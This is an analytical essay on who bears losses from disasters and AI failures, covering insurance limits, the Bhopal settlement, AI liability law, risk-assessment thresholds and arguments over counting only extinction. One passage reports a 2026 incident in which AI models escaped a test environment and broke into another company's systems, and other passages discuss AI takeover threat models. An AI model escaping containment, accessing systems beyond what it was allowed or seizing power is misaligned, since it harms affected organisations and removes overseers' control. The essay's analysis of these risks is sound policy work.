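Insurance works best when few customers claim at the same time. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a given year, and each pays $1,200 for cover. The insurer collects $12 million and expects to pay out $10 million. If the losses are independent, claims will almost never exceed $13 million. If the losses would instead all come from one event, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Insurers therefore often limit or exclude cover for wars, nuclear accidents and floods.

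In many poor countries, insurance pays for less than a tenth of disaster losses. The uninsured have to rely on savings or the state, and losing $1,000 usually does more harm to a poor household than to a rich one.

State relief can reach people without insurance, but it does not necessarily reduce inequality. In *Damages Done*, Howell and Elliott (2019) followed 3,408 American women from 1999 to 2013 and compared changes in their families' wealth with property damage from natural hazards in their counties. The results for men were similar. The table gives the estimated change in wealth for otherwise similar people.

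| | County with $100,000 of damage | County with $10 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| White | +$26,000 | +$126,000 |
| Black | +$19,000 | −$27,000 |
| Latino | +$72,000 | −$29,000 |
| Other, mostly Asian | +$21,000 | −$10,000 |

White women gained $7,000 more than Black women where there was little damage, and $153,000 more where there was a lot. Renters and people with less education also fell behind as damage rose. Differences in private insurance spending explained very little of this.

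Wealth gaps also widened more in counties that received more money from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), even when the damage was the same. White women in counties that received $900 million gained $55,000 more than those in counties that received $1,000, while Black women in the high-aid counties did $82,000 worse than those in low-aid counties. Howell and Elliott argue that this happens because American disaster programmes mainly restore property. A homeowner may get an insurance payout and a cheap loan, while a tenant faces a higher rent because the storm destroyed other flats.

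Howell and Elliott took their aid figures from FEMA's Public Assistance programme, which mostly pays for roads, public buildings and clearing debris, so their study is not good evidence that grants to households increase inequality. The same storm also does more damage in dollars where property is expensive and rising quickly in price, and homeowners in those places might have grown richer without a storm. Most of the effect appeared as damage and aid built up over time in the same people's counties, so permanent differences between counties probably do not explain it, but differences in how fast house prices rose still could.

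The comparisons are also between extremes. In a 2018 Common Dreams article, the researchers describe the real case of Monmouth, New Jersey, where they attribute $111,000 of the growth in the white–Black wealth gap to disasters.

Relief that restores property would do little after mass job loss, which destroys no buildings. Unemployment benefits would matter much more.

### How donors allocate disaster aid

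Foreign disaster aid depends partly on things unrelated to need. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied the US government's response to about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. A disaster was less likely to receive American relief if other events, such as the Olympic Games, dominated the news at the time. They estimate that a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. Since the date of an earthquake has nothing to do with the Olympics, this is strong evidence that news coverage itself affects aid. Fink and Redaelli (2011) found that major donors also favoured nearby countries, oil exporters and their own former colonies.

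Aid can still be large. Development aid to Honduras rose from $361 million in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 1999, after Hurricane Mitch (Raschky and Schwindt 2009, *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma*). But Raschky and Schwindt worry that governments that expect such help will prepare less. In their data, countries that had relied more on aid had more deaths from storms, though the evidence for floods and earthquakes was mixed. The cause is hard to establish, because countries that receive a lot of aid may also have weak governments for other reasons.

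Victims of a worldwide AI failure would get less outside aid than victims of a hurricane, because donor countries would have victims of their own. Rich countries bought COVID-19 vaccines for their own people first, and they might also keep generators or engineers at home.

### The Bhopal disaster

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 32 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Poor squatters lived in huts beside the plant's southern edge, and the wind blew the gas over them and into the most crowded parts of the city. The cold air kept the gas close to the ground.

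The death toll from the Bhopal disaster is still disputed. In 1986 an American court put it at up to 2,100. The official figure is now 5,295 dead and another 568,292 injured, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Krishnan (2020), in *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*, reports other estimates as high as 15,000 or 25,000 deaths.

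Union Carbide India, an Indian company 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide, ran the Bhopal plant. Lawyers for the victims sued the parent company in the United States because Indian courts were slow and Indian law offered poor remedies for mass accidents. The first American lawsuit came four days after the leak, and 144 more followed. In 1985 India passed a law that gave its government the sole right to represent the victims.

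The American judge, John Keenan, dismissed the case in May 1986 without deciding who was to blame. He relied on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case if a court elsewhere is adequate and more convenient. He wrote in his ruling, *In re Union Carbide Corporation Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (Keenan, 1986), that most of the witnesses and evidence were in India, that Indian agencies had licensed and inspected the plant, and that Indian law would probably apply. He also thought that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism", although the Indian government had asked him to keep it.

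India then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, before any trial, Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million, about a seventh of the claim, and it paid on time that year. The money could not be distributed to victims until 1991, when India's Supreme Court upheld the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity*. Officials were still distributing the remainder after 2004.

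Each victim's share was small. The court's rough breakdown left about 700 million rupees for an assumed 3,000 deaths, or around $15,000 each. The court also assumed 50,000 minor injuries, whereas officials later counted 527,894. The $470 million settlement comes to about $820 for each person in the official count, before interest. The settlement cost Union Carbide much less than that total suggests. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Union Carbide's Bhopal Settlement Is a Disaster in Itself* cites analysts who expected it to take only $20 million from the company's record 1988 profits of $720 million, presumably because insurance and money already set aside covered the rest.

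India accepted so little partly because Union Carbide had few assets there. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) puts them at around 1 billion rupees, about an eighth of the settlement. To collect a larger award, India would have had to go back to the American courts. Union Carbide could then have argued that India's rule of absolute liability, which allows almost no defence, violated its right to due process. A longer legal fight might have won more money, but it might also have produced nothing for another decade.

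In 1991 India's Supreme Court ordered the Indian government to cover any shortfall and to buy medical insurance for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance. In 2010 it asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more, and in 2023 the court refused, partly because the government had alleged no fraud in the settlement. Victims also went back to the American courts, where Krishnan counts sixteen further rulings by Judge Keenan up to 2014, none of which ended in a victory for them. Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, maintains in its *Government of India Curative Petition* that it has no connection to the disaster and that Indian courts have no jurisdiction over it.

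### AI liability and insurance in 2026

AI law has developed mainly around harm to individuals. Under a revised European Union directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it too difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not lost jobs. It exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

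In the United States, victims rely mostly on state law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge also accepted that the company's app could count as a product. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not produce a final ruling.

Causation would be a bigger obstacle after a large disaster. If a terrorist used several AI models and a textbook to make a pathogen, a victim's family might have to show that the terrorist would not have succeeded without one particular model. The developer could reply that the terrorist's crime was the real cause.

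Insurers are trying to limit their share of the losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI more broadly. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that insurers could cope with a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not with thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake. Some insurers sell special AI policies, but these also have limits.

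Cyber insurance has a similar gap. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. That exclusion would probably cover a long blackout caused by an AI-assisted attack during a war.

### When the company cannot pay

A court can order a company to pay any amount, but victims can collect only what the company and its insurers have. Shareholders normally lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company with $10 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims get at most one cent per dollar, and less if secured lenders are paid first. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". It has too little reason to be careful, because a $1 trillion disaster costs its owners no more than a $10 billion one.

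Character.AI is a small example. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links the company to several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with more than $50 million in debt according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December, it announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

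The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on these terms takes over the business without its old debts, and anyone with a claim has to seek a share of the sale price. If the sale raised $32 million and $12 million went to secured lenders and legal costs, $20 million would be left for all other claims. If those claims came to $100 million, a family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million.

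Lawsuits may not have been the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that mentions potential litigation costs alongside the high cost of running the business. Families could also sue Google, which has far more money, but victims of other small AI companies may have no rich defendant.

Even the largest AI companies could not pay for a catastrophe. If an epidemic killed a million people and courts awarded $1 million for each death, the bill would be $1 trillion. A company might be worth that much before the epidemic, but its shares would collapse once investors learned that it was responsible.

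### Compulsory insurance, state backstops and shared profits

One proposal is to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as drivers must. Victims would then have some money to claim even if the company failed, and insurers would have a reason to charge reckless companies more. But insurers will not sell unlimited cover, so compulsory insurance would not pay for the worst disasters.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of harm in a way that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $1 billion, and a court could add some or all of that to the damages. This could make companies more careful. It would do little for later victims, because the money would go to the plaintiffs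 in the smaller case, and it would not work if a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first.

Nuclear power offers a model for larger losses. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. If five AI companies had to contribute up to $20 billion each, they could cover a tenth of the losses from the $1 trillion epidemic.

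The 2011 Fukushima accident suggests how much of the loss the state might have to cover. Japan had required the plant's operator to have 120 billion yen of cover, but compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times as much, and the government advanced most of the money. Cristian Trout (2024) proposes that governments act as insurer of last resort for AI and charge developers fees based on expert estimates of the risk. A rich state could probably cover its own residents this way, but it would have to decide whether to cover foreigners too.

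Regulators also know where every nuclear reactor is and who owns it. It would be much harder to collect fees for an AI model that anyone can download and modify.

Insurance and liability do not help people who lose work to AI, since replacing a worker with a better machine is usually legal. Sharing profits could help them, and under the "windfall clause" that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would give about $250 billion a year, more than all rich countries together gave in official aid in 2024.

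AI companies' promises to share future profits would be worth nothing if competition kept those profits low or an AI failure wiped them out. Companies would also have to sign before they knew whether they would succeed, and governments might prefer to tax the money and spend it in their own countries.

### Claims from countries without AI developers

Suppose an attack assisted by an American developer's AI shuts down a hospital in Kenya and a dialysis patient dies. The family could sue the hospital, but it may have little money and may have done nothing wrong. They could also sue the developer in a Kenyan court, but if it had no assets in Kenya, they would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, as India would have had to do.

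The family could instead sue in the United States, where a judge could dismiss the case on the same grounds Judge Keenan used. Their position would be stronger than the Bhopal victims' in one respect, because the records of how a company trained and tested its model would be in the United States, whereas most of the evidence about the plant was in India. But the death would still have happened in Kenya, where the doctors are, and Kenyan law might apply.

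Cross-border claims sometimes succeed. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its Zambian subsidiary, and in 2025 the High Court in London found BHP liable for a 2015 dam collapse in Brazil. Both companies had strong ties to Britain, but most leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

Governments could claim compensation on their citizens' behalf if a treaty allowed it. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million and received C$3 million. AI has no equivalent treaty, and countries with large AI industries would have little reason to sign one unless they expected to be victims too.

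Philippine law requires employers to pay workers whom they replace with labour-saving machines, usually at least a month's wages for each year of service. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to AI could claim this from the local employer in a labour tribunal, if the employer was still solvent. The foreign client that cancelled the call centre's contract and the company that built the AI would normally owe the worker nothing.

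## What AI risk assessments count, and the case for counting only extinction

Governments that want to prevent losses from AI, not just pay for them afterwards, have to decide which losses to measure. Published assessments of AI risk set very different thresholds. California's law covers losses starting at about fifty deaths or serious injuries, while some researchers count only human extinction.

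### Thresholds from fifty deaths to extinction

Many AI researchers have given a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster. These numbers are hard to compare because people have different disasters in mind. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question combined human extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%, but two researchers who both gave that answer might disagree about whether anyone would die.

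The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction and smaller catastrophes separately. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%.

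Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the experts thought AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors as to cause extinction. For the superforecasters, the ratio was nearly five. By these estimates, an assessment that counted only extinction would leave out at least three-quarters of the chance of catastrophe. The tournament took place before ChatGPT, so the absolute probabilities are likely out of date.

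Laws set much lower thresholds. California's law on frontier AI (the most powerful models) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

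The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, although an earlier Senate bill set the threshold at 100 people. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

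The California and New York definitions both leave out many losses that a partial failure could cause. Mass job loss would not count, because it is not a single incident and lost wages are not damaged property. Harm from lawful federal government activity does not count either, so deaths abroad in a lawful American military operation would be left out. Under New York's law, a fall in share prices is also not property damage, which excludes a loss that would fall mostly on richer people. Both states require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but developers do not have to say who would be harmed.

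The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies that sign it must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and they decide what level of risk is acceptable. The code also mentions discrimination among the other risks to consider, so it comes somewhat closer than the American laws to addressing who would bear the losses.

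AI developers have their own frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used very similar figures. In practice, developers using these frameworks mostly test what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and do not forecast how many people would die.

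| Assessment | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| 2026 survey of 272 experts | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion of losses |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | More than 10% of humanity killed within five years |
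| Extinction-only assessments | Everyone killed |

None of these thresholds depends on who the victims are. This is fair in that fifty deaths count the same in a rich suburb as in a squatter settlement. But a government that knows only that fifty people would die cannot decide whether to buy generators for rural clinics or vaccinate bus drivers first.

### The 2026 survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares 24 kinds of AI risk and assesses who is vulnerable to each. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 severity ratings.

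For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Besides deaths and financial losses, the scale covered harms such as the loss of privacy and democracy. "Global democratic collapse", for example, counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. The experts did this twice, once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

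They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new measures were taken. With pragmatic measures in place, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance. The table shows the average answers for some of the most severe risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
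| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures. So several of the risks the experts thought hardest to reduce would probably leave most people alive.

On the survey's scale, a 10% chance of catastrophe is much less alarming than a 10% chance of a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in the United States in 2005, but its roughly $125 billion of damage would be enough to count as catastrophic. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 46,000 people but caused only about $8 billion of damage, so it would count as "severe", one level lower. Although the scale does not mention income, measuring damage in dollars means that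 losses in rich countries reach a given level sooner.

The experts' probabilities may also be too high. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe, so their figures do not directly contradict the survey's. The survey's 18 probabilities also cannot be added together, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

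The experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable of seven groups. The second group includes members of the public, consumers and employees whom AI decisions affect. They rated both groups highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and companies that provide computing power and data only minimally vulnerable to most of them. The experts assigned most responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study compares this to aviation, where passengers are in danger and manufacturers and regulators are responsible for safety. It adds that the legal and other pressures that make aircraft manufacturers careful are weak or missing for AI.

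The study breaks vulnerability down by industry, but not by country or income. It rates information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. Agriculture shares a category with mining, construction and manufacturing, so smallholdings and car factories get the same rating. A pensioner in London and a farmer in Burundi both count as affected stakeholders, even though an epidemic or a rise in food prices would threaten them very differently.

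The definition of vulnerability could also make poor people look safer than they are. It combines how much harm a group would suffer with how much it interacts with or depends on AI, whereas disaster researchers usually separate vulnerability from exposure. People who rarely use AI might score low even if an AI-assisted attack on a port would leave them without food.

The study treats inequality as one of the 24 risks. Readers can therefore compare the danger from inequality with the danger from cyberattacks, but they cannot find out who would die in a cyberattack.

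### The case for giving extinction priority

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more. It would also prevent every later generation from existing, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years.

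Most people do disagree with Parfit at first. When Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a similar comparison to Americans in a 2019 study, only about a quarter thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was the greater one. The share rose to about three-quarters when the researchers asked people to assume that survivors would have a very long and extremely good future.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) puts numbers on the future. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be

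10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. On these figures, almost any effect on extinction risk matters more than any other effect.

To conclude that an AI risk assessment can ignore everything except extinction, one needs roughly five premises:

1. Future lives matter as much as present ones.
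2. If humanity survives, the future will contain an enormous number of good lives.
3. It is a great loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.
4. Humanity would recover from almost any disaster that left survivors.
5. People can do things now that predictably make extinction less likely.

The claim that future lives matter equally is probably the easiest of these to defend. If a life lost 1% of its value each year, one person today would matter more than 20,000 people living a thousand years from now, which is hard to believe. Caring more about one's own family or country is different from thinking that a death is less bad because it happens later.

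Whether the future will be so large depends on later risks as well as present ones. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that saving humanity this century achieves much less if it is likely to die out in the next. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to survive for nine more centuries. Eliminating only this century's risk would raise that to ten, a gain of about 10 billion lives if the population stays near its present size. That is an enormous benefit, but it is close to the number of people alive today and one-millionth of Bostrom's figure. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century. Some people expect advanced AI to make this possible, but nobody has shown that it would.

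The lives also have to be good. Grey and Segerie describe futures in which vast numbers of artificial minds suffer. If such futures were likely, preserving humanity at any cost would be much less attractive.

Many people deny that it is a great loss if possible people never exist. They think death is bad for the person who dies, but someone who is never born loses nothing. Extinction would then be about 1% worse than Parfit's 99% war, because it would kill about 1% more people. But most people also think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be full of agony, and it is hard to explain why future misery counts if future happiness does not. People can also want humanity to continue for other reasons, such as its science and art, but the value of these is harder to multiply by 10¹⁶ possible future lives.

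The claim that survivors would recover is more plausible for some disasters than for others. Europe recovered from the Black Death. Grey and Segerie cite Rodriguez (2020), who estimates that the chance of a collapse without recovery is extremely low. But because the future in Bostrom's argument is so large, even a small chance of permanent collapse would matter. The tournament's experts judged catastrophes with survivors to be three times as likely as extinction. If they were right, and one in three of these catastrophes led to permanent collapse, such catastrophes would threaten the long-term future as much as extinction. That fraction seems far too high for epidemics or blackouts.

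Survivors of an epidemic can rebuild their governments, but survivors of an AI takeover would live under AI systems that might never give up power. Most of the future Parfit and Bostrom hoped for could be lost even if nobody died. Bostrom accepts this and counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. His argument therefore supports giving priority to permanent losses, including some with billions of survivors, and does not justify counting only extinction.

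The last premise is true of some measures but hard to apply to very small changes in risk. Making it harder to order the DNA of dangerous viruses very probably lowers the chance of extinction. Nobody could tell whether a new AI research programme had changed that chance by a millionth of a percentage point, or even whether it had raised or lowered it. If a rise and a fall of the same size were equally likely, the expected benefit would be zero, however many future people there were.

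### Objections to counting only extinction

Even people who accept all five premises may have duties that depend on who is alive now. A government has promised to protect its citizens, and an AI company owes something to the people its products endanger. A health minister who refused to prepare for an epidemic because it would leave survivors would be failing at the job. These duties are also a reason to prevent extinction, which would kill every citizen. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that the lives of present people alone would justify spending far more to prevent global catastrophes than governments now do. But if the argument rests on present lives, a death in a partial failure counts as much as a death in an extinction.

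Another objection is that smaller disasters can make extinction or permanent collapse more likely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts this accumulative path with a "decisive" one, in which a single event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines how the smaller harms might combine. It assumes that no single group dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to respond, and AI systems do not pursue unlimited goals. In this scenario, several AI harms would arrive together, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons.

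Bales argues that these harms could do more damage together than separately because some weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest, and disinformation may make it harder to agree on what is wrong. Governments and hospitals may also run out of capacity. At its worst, COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little capacity for anything else.

Bales thinks this could lead to permanent rule by a small group or to gradual disempowerment. It could also make a takeover easier, since an AI system would need less skill to seize power from a society that had already given it much of that power and could no longer organise a response.

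One of Bales's mechanisms depends on who loses. If rich people have private hospitals and live in gated communities, they may notice less of the harm and have less reason to stop it. Unequal losses could therefore allow a problem to grow until it threatened everyone. If this is right, even someone who cares only about extinction should want to know whether the people with the power to act are among the early victims.

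The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Bales cites Jared Diamond's argument that insulated elites contributed to the collapse of some past societies. But wealth does not always insulate people, as the worst plagues showed, and voters can sometimes force a comfortable government to act. Bales also concedes that a dramatic accident could do some good by leading to stricter regulation. He concentrates on how things could go badly, and tries to show only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate.

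Counting only extinction can also favour the wrong remedies. Suppose a government builds a sealed refuge for 10,000 people, and an engineered disease then kills everyone outside. The refuge would count as a success in an extinction-only assessment, although eight billion people had died. Backup power in hospitals, unemployment benefits or a treaty on sharing vaccines would count for almost nothing. Some measures, such as stopping people from making the pathogen, are good by any standard, so the choice of what to count matters most when a government must fund either a refuge or a hospital.

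Another question is who decides which harms count as AI risks. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that research on existential risk has relied too heavily on the moral views of a small and unrepresentative group, including the view that extinction is so bad because of the loss of possible future people. They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, and to give the public more say in both.

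Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, make a similar complaint about AI companies. They argue that the companies treat risk as a property of the model, something to measure and then reduce with technical safeguards. In their view, this leaves the companies' own staff in charge of the problem and pushes aside questions about people's rights and who should compensate them. One of their examples is from 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. News reports described a "rogue" agent, but an independent investigation also found that several human design decisions had contributed.

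The survey of 272 experts gives some support to the complaint about representation. Of the 211 experts whose region it reports, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. A more varied group might have given the same probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, but it might also have wanted to rate countries and income groups as well as industries.

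Defenders of extinction-only assessments can fairly reply that extinction is the only outcome that leaves nobody out, so assessors need not argue about whose losses to include. This is an advantage, but it comes from excluding every outcome in which some people lose more than others. If Cremer and Kemp are right, assessors should not make the decision to exclude them alone.

### When the number of deaths would change a decision

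Greenblatt estimates deaths in a takeover in his notes for Redwood Research, but he argues there that the number should change few decisions. He thinks most people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, and whether they think it has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. In all these cases, humanity would lose power and probably most of its good future, so preventing a takeover would be extremely important.

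This argument is convincing for someone choosing between ways to prevent an AI takeover. Research that makes AI systems more honest is useful whether a dishonest one would kill two billion people or seven billion. The argument is also convincing for anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future, since that future could be lost either way.

It is less convincing for someone who cares mainly about people now alive and has to choose between different dangers. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, and another would prevent 40 million expected deaths from epidemics. The value of the first depends on how many people a takeover would kill:

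| Share of people a takeover would kill | Expected deaths prevented by cutting its chance by one point |
|---|---|
| 25% | 20 million |
| 90% | 72 million |

At 25%, the epidemic programme would save twice as many people as the takeover programme, but at 90% the takeover programme would save nearly twice as many. Greenblatt's range is therefore wide enough to reverse the decision for someone who counts only present lives.

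The number of deaths would also matter to people planning for a takeover they might not be able to prevent. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths in failed takeover attempts without stopping AI systems from eventually taking over. A government losing control would have to decide whether to keep fighting, and its decision might depend on whether the AI system was likely to spare people who surrendered.

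Greenblatt's argument does not apply to failures in which people stay in control. After a blackout or an epidemic, there may still be a future to protect, and the main question is how many people die before services recover. Someone has to choose which hospitals get fuel and which countries get vaccines, and a figure for the share of humanity killed helps little with either choice.

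## How to include the distribution of losses in a risk assessment

Two dangers can have the same expected number of deaths but differ in who is likely to die and in whether anyone survives. For example, a danger could threaten two people, Ann and Bob, in three ways. In case A, Ann certainly dies and Bob certainly lives. In case B, each tosses a separate coin and dies if it lands on tails. In case C, one coin is tossed for both of them, and both die if it lands on tails.

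| | A: Ann dies | B: two coins | C: one coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's risk and Bob's risk | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that exactly one dies | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that both die | 0% | 25% | 50% |

An assessment based on expected deaths would rate the three cases as equally bad. One that counted only extinction would rate case A, in which Ann bears all the risk, as the least bad.

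### Equal risks and large death tolls

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a preference for avoiding large death tolls. Suppose a planner gives a value, v, to each possible number of deaths and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Case A is worth v(1). Case B is worth ¼v(0) + ½v(1) + ¼v(2), so the planner prefers B, where the risks are equal, only if

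v(0) − v(1) > v(1) − v(2)

The first death must matter more than the second. Someone averse to catastrophes thinks instead that each further death makes things worse by more than the last, and so must prefer A.

The conflict arises even when no one faces certain death. If Ann's risk is 80% and Bob's is 20%, and the risks are independent, the chance that both die is 16%. Moving both risks to 50% keeps expected deaths at one but raises the chance that both die to 25%. The chance that both survive also rises from 16% to 25%.

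Keeney's result rests on three main assumptions:

1. The options have the same expected number of deaths and are alike in other ways, such as their benefits.
2. People's risks are independent.
3. The planner judges options by expected utility and cares only about how many people die.

The third assumption is stronger than it looks, because it means a planner can favour equal risks only by adopting an odd attitude to the number of deaths. A planner who valued equality for its own sake could prefer B to A and still dread large death tolls, but would have to decide how to trade equality off against avoiding them.

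Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI, because one fault can harm many people at once. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows what happens without it. In a new case, D, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies. Each has a 50% risk, as in case B, but exactly one of them dies, as in case A, so the conflict disappears.

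Bernard and colleagues proved that equalising two people's risks of death makes it more likely that both will die, unless the correlation between the risks falls. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob start with independent risks of 50% and 25%, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. If both risks become 37.5%, that chance could be anything from zero to 37.5%, depending on how the risks are correlated.

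New technology can make risks both more equal and more closely linked. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a car navigation system that makes drivers' accident risks more equal but has a software bug that could make it fail in every car on the same day. An AI diagnostic system could similarly bring rural hospitals up to the standard of city ones, then fail in all of them at once.

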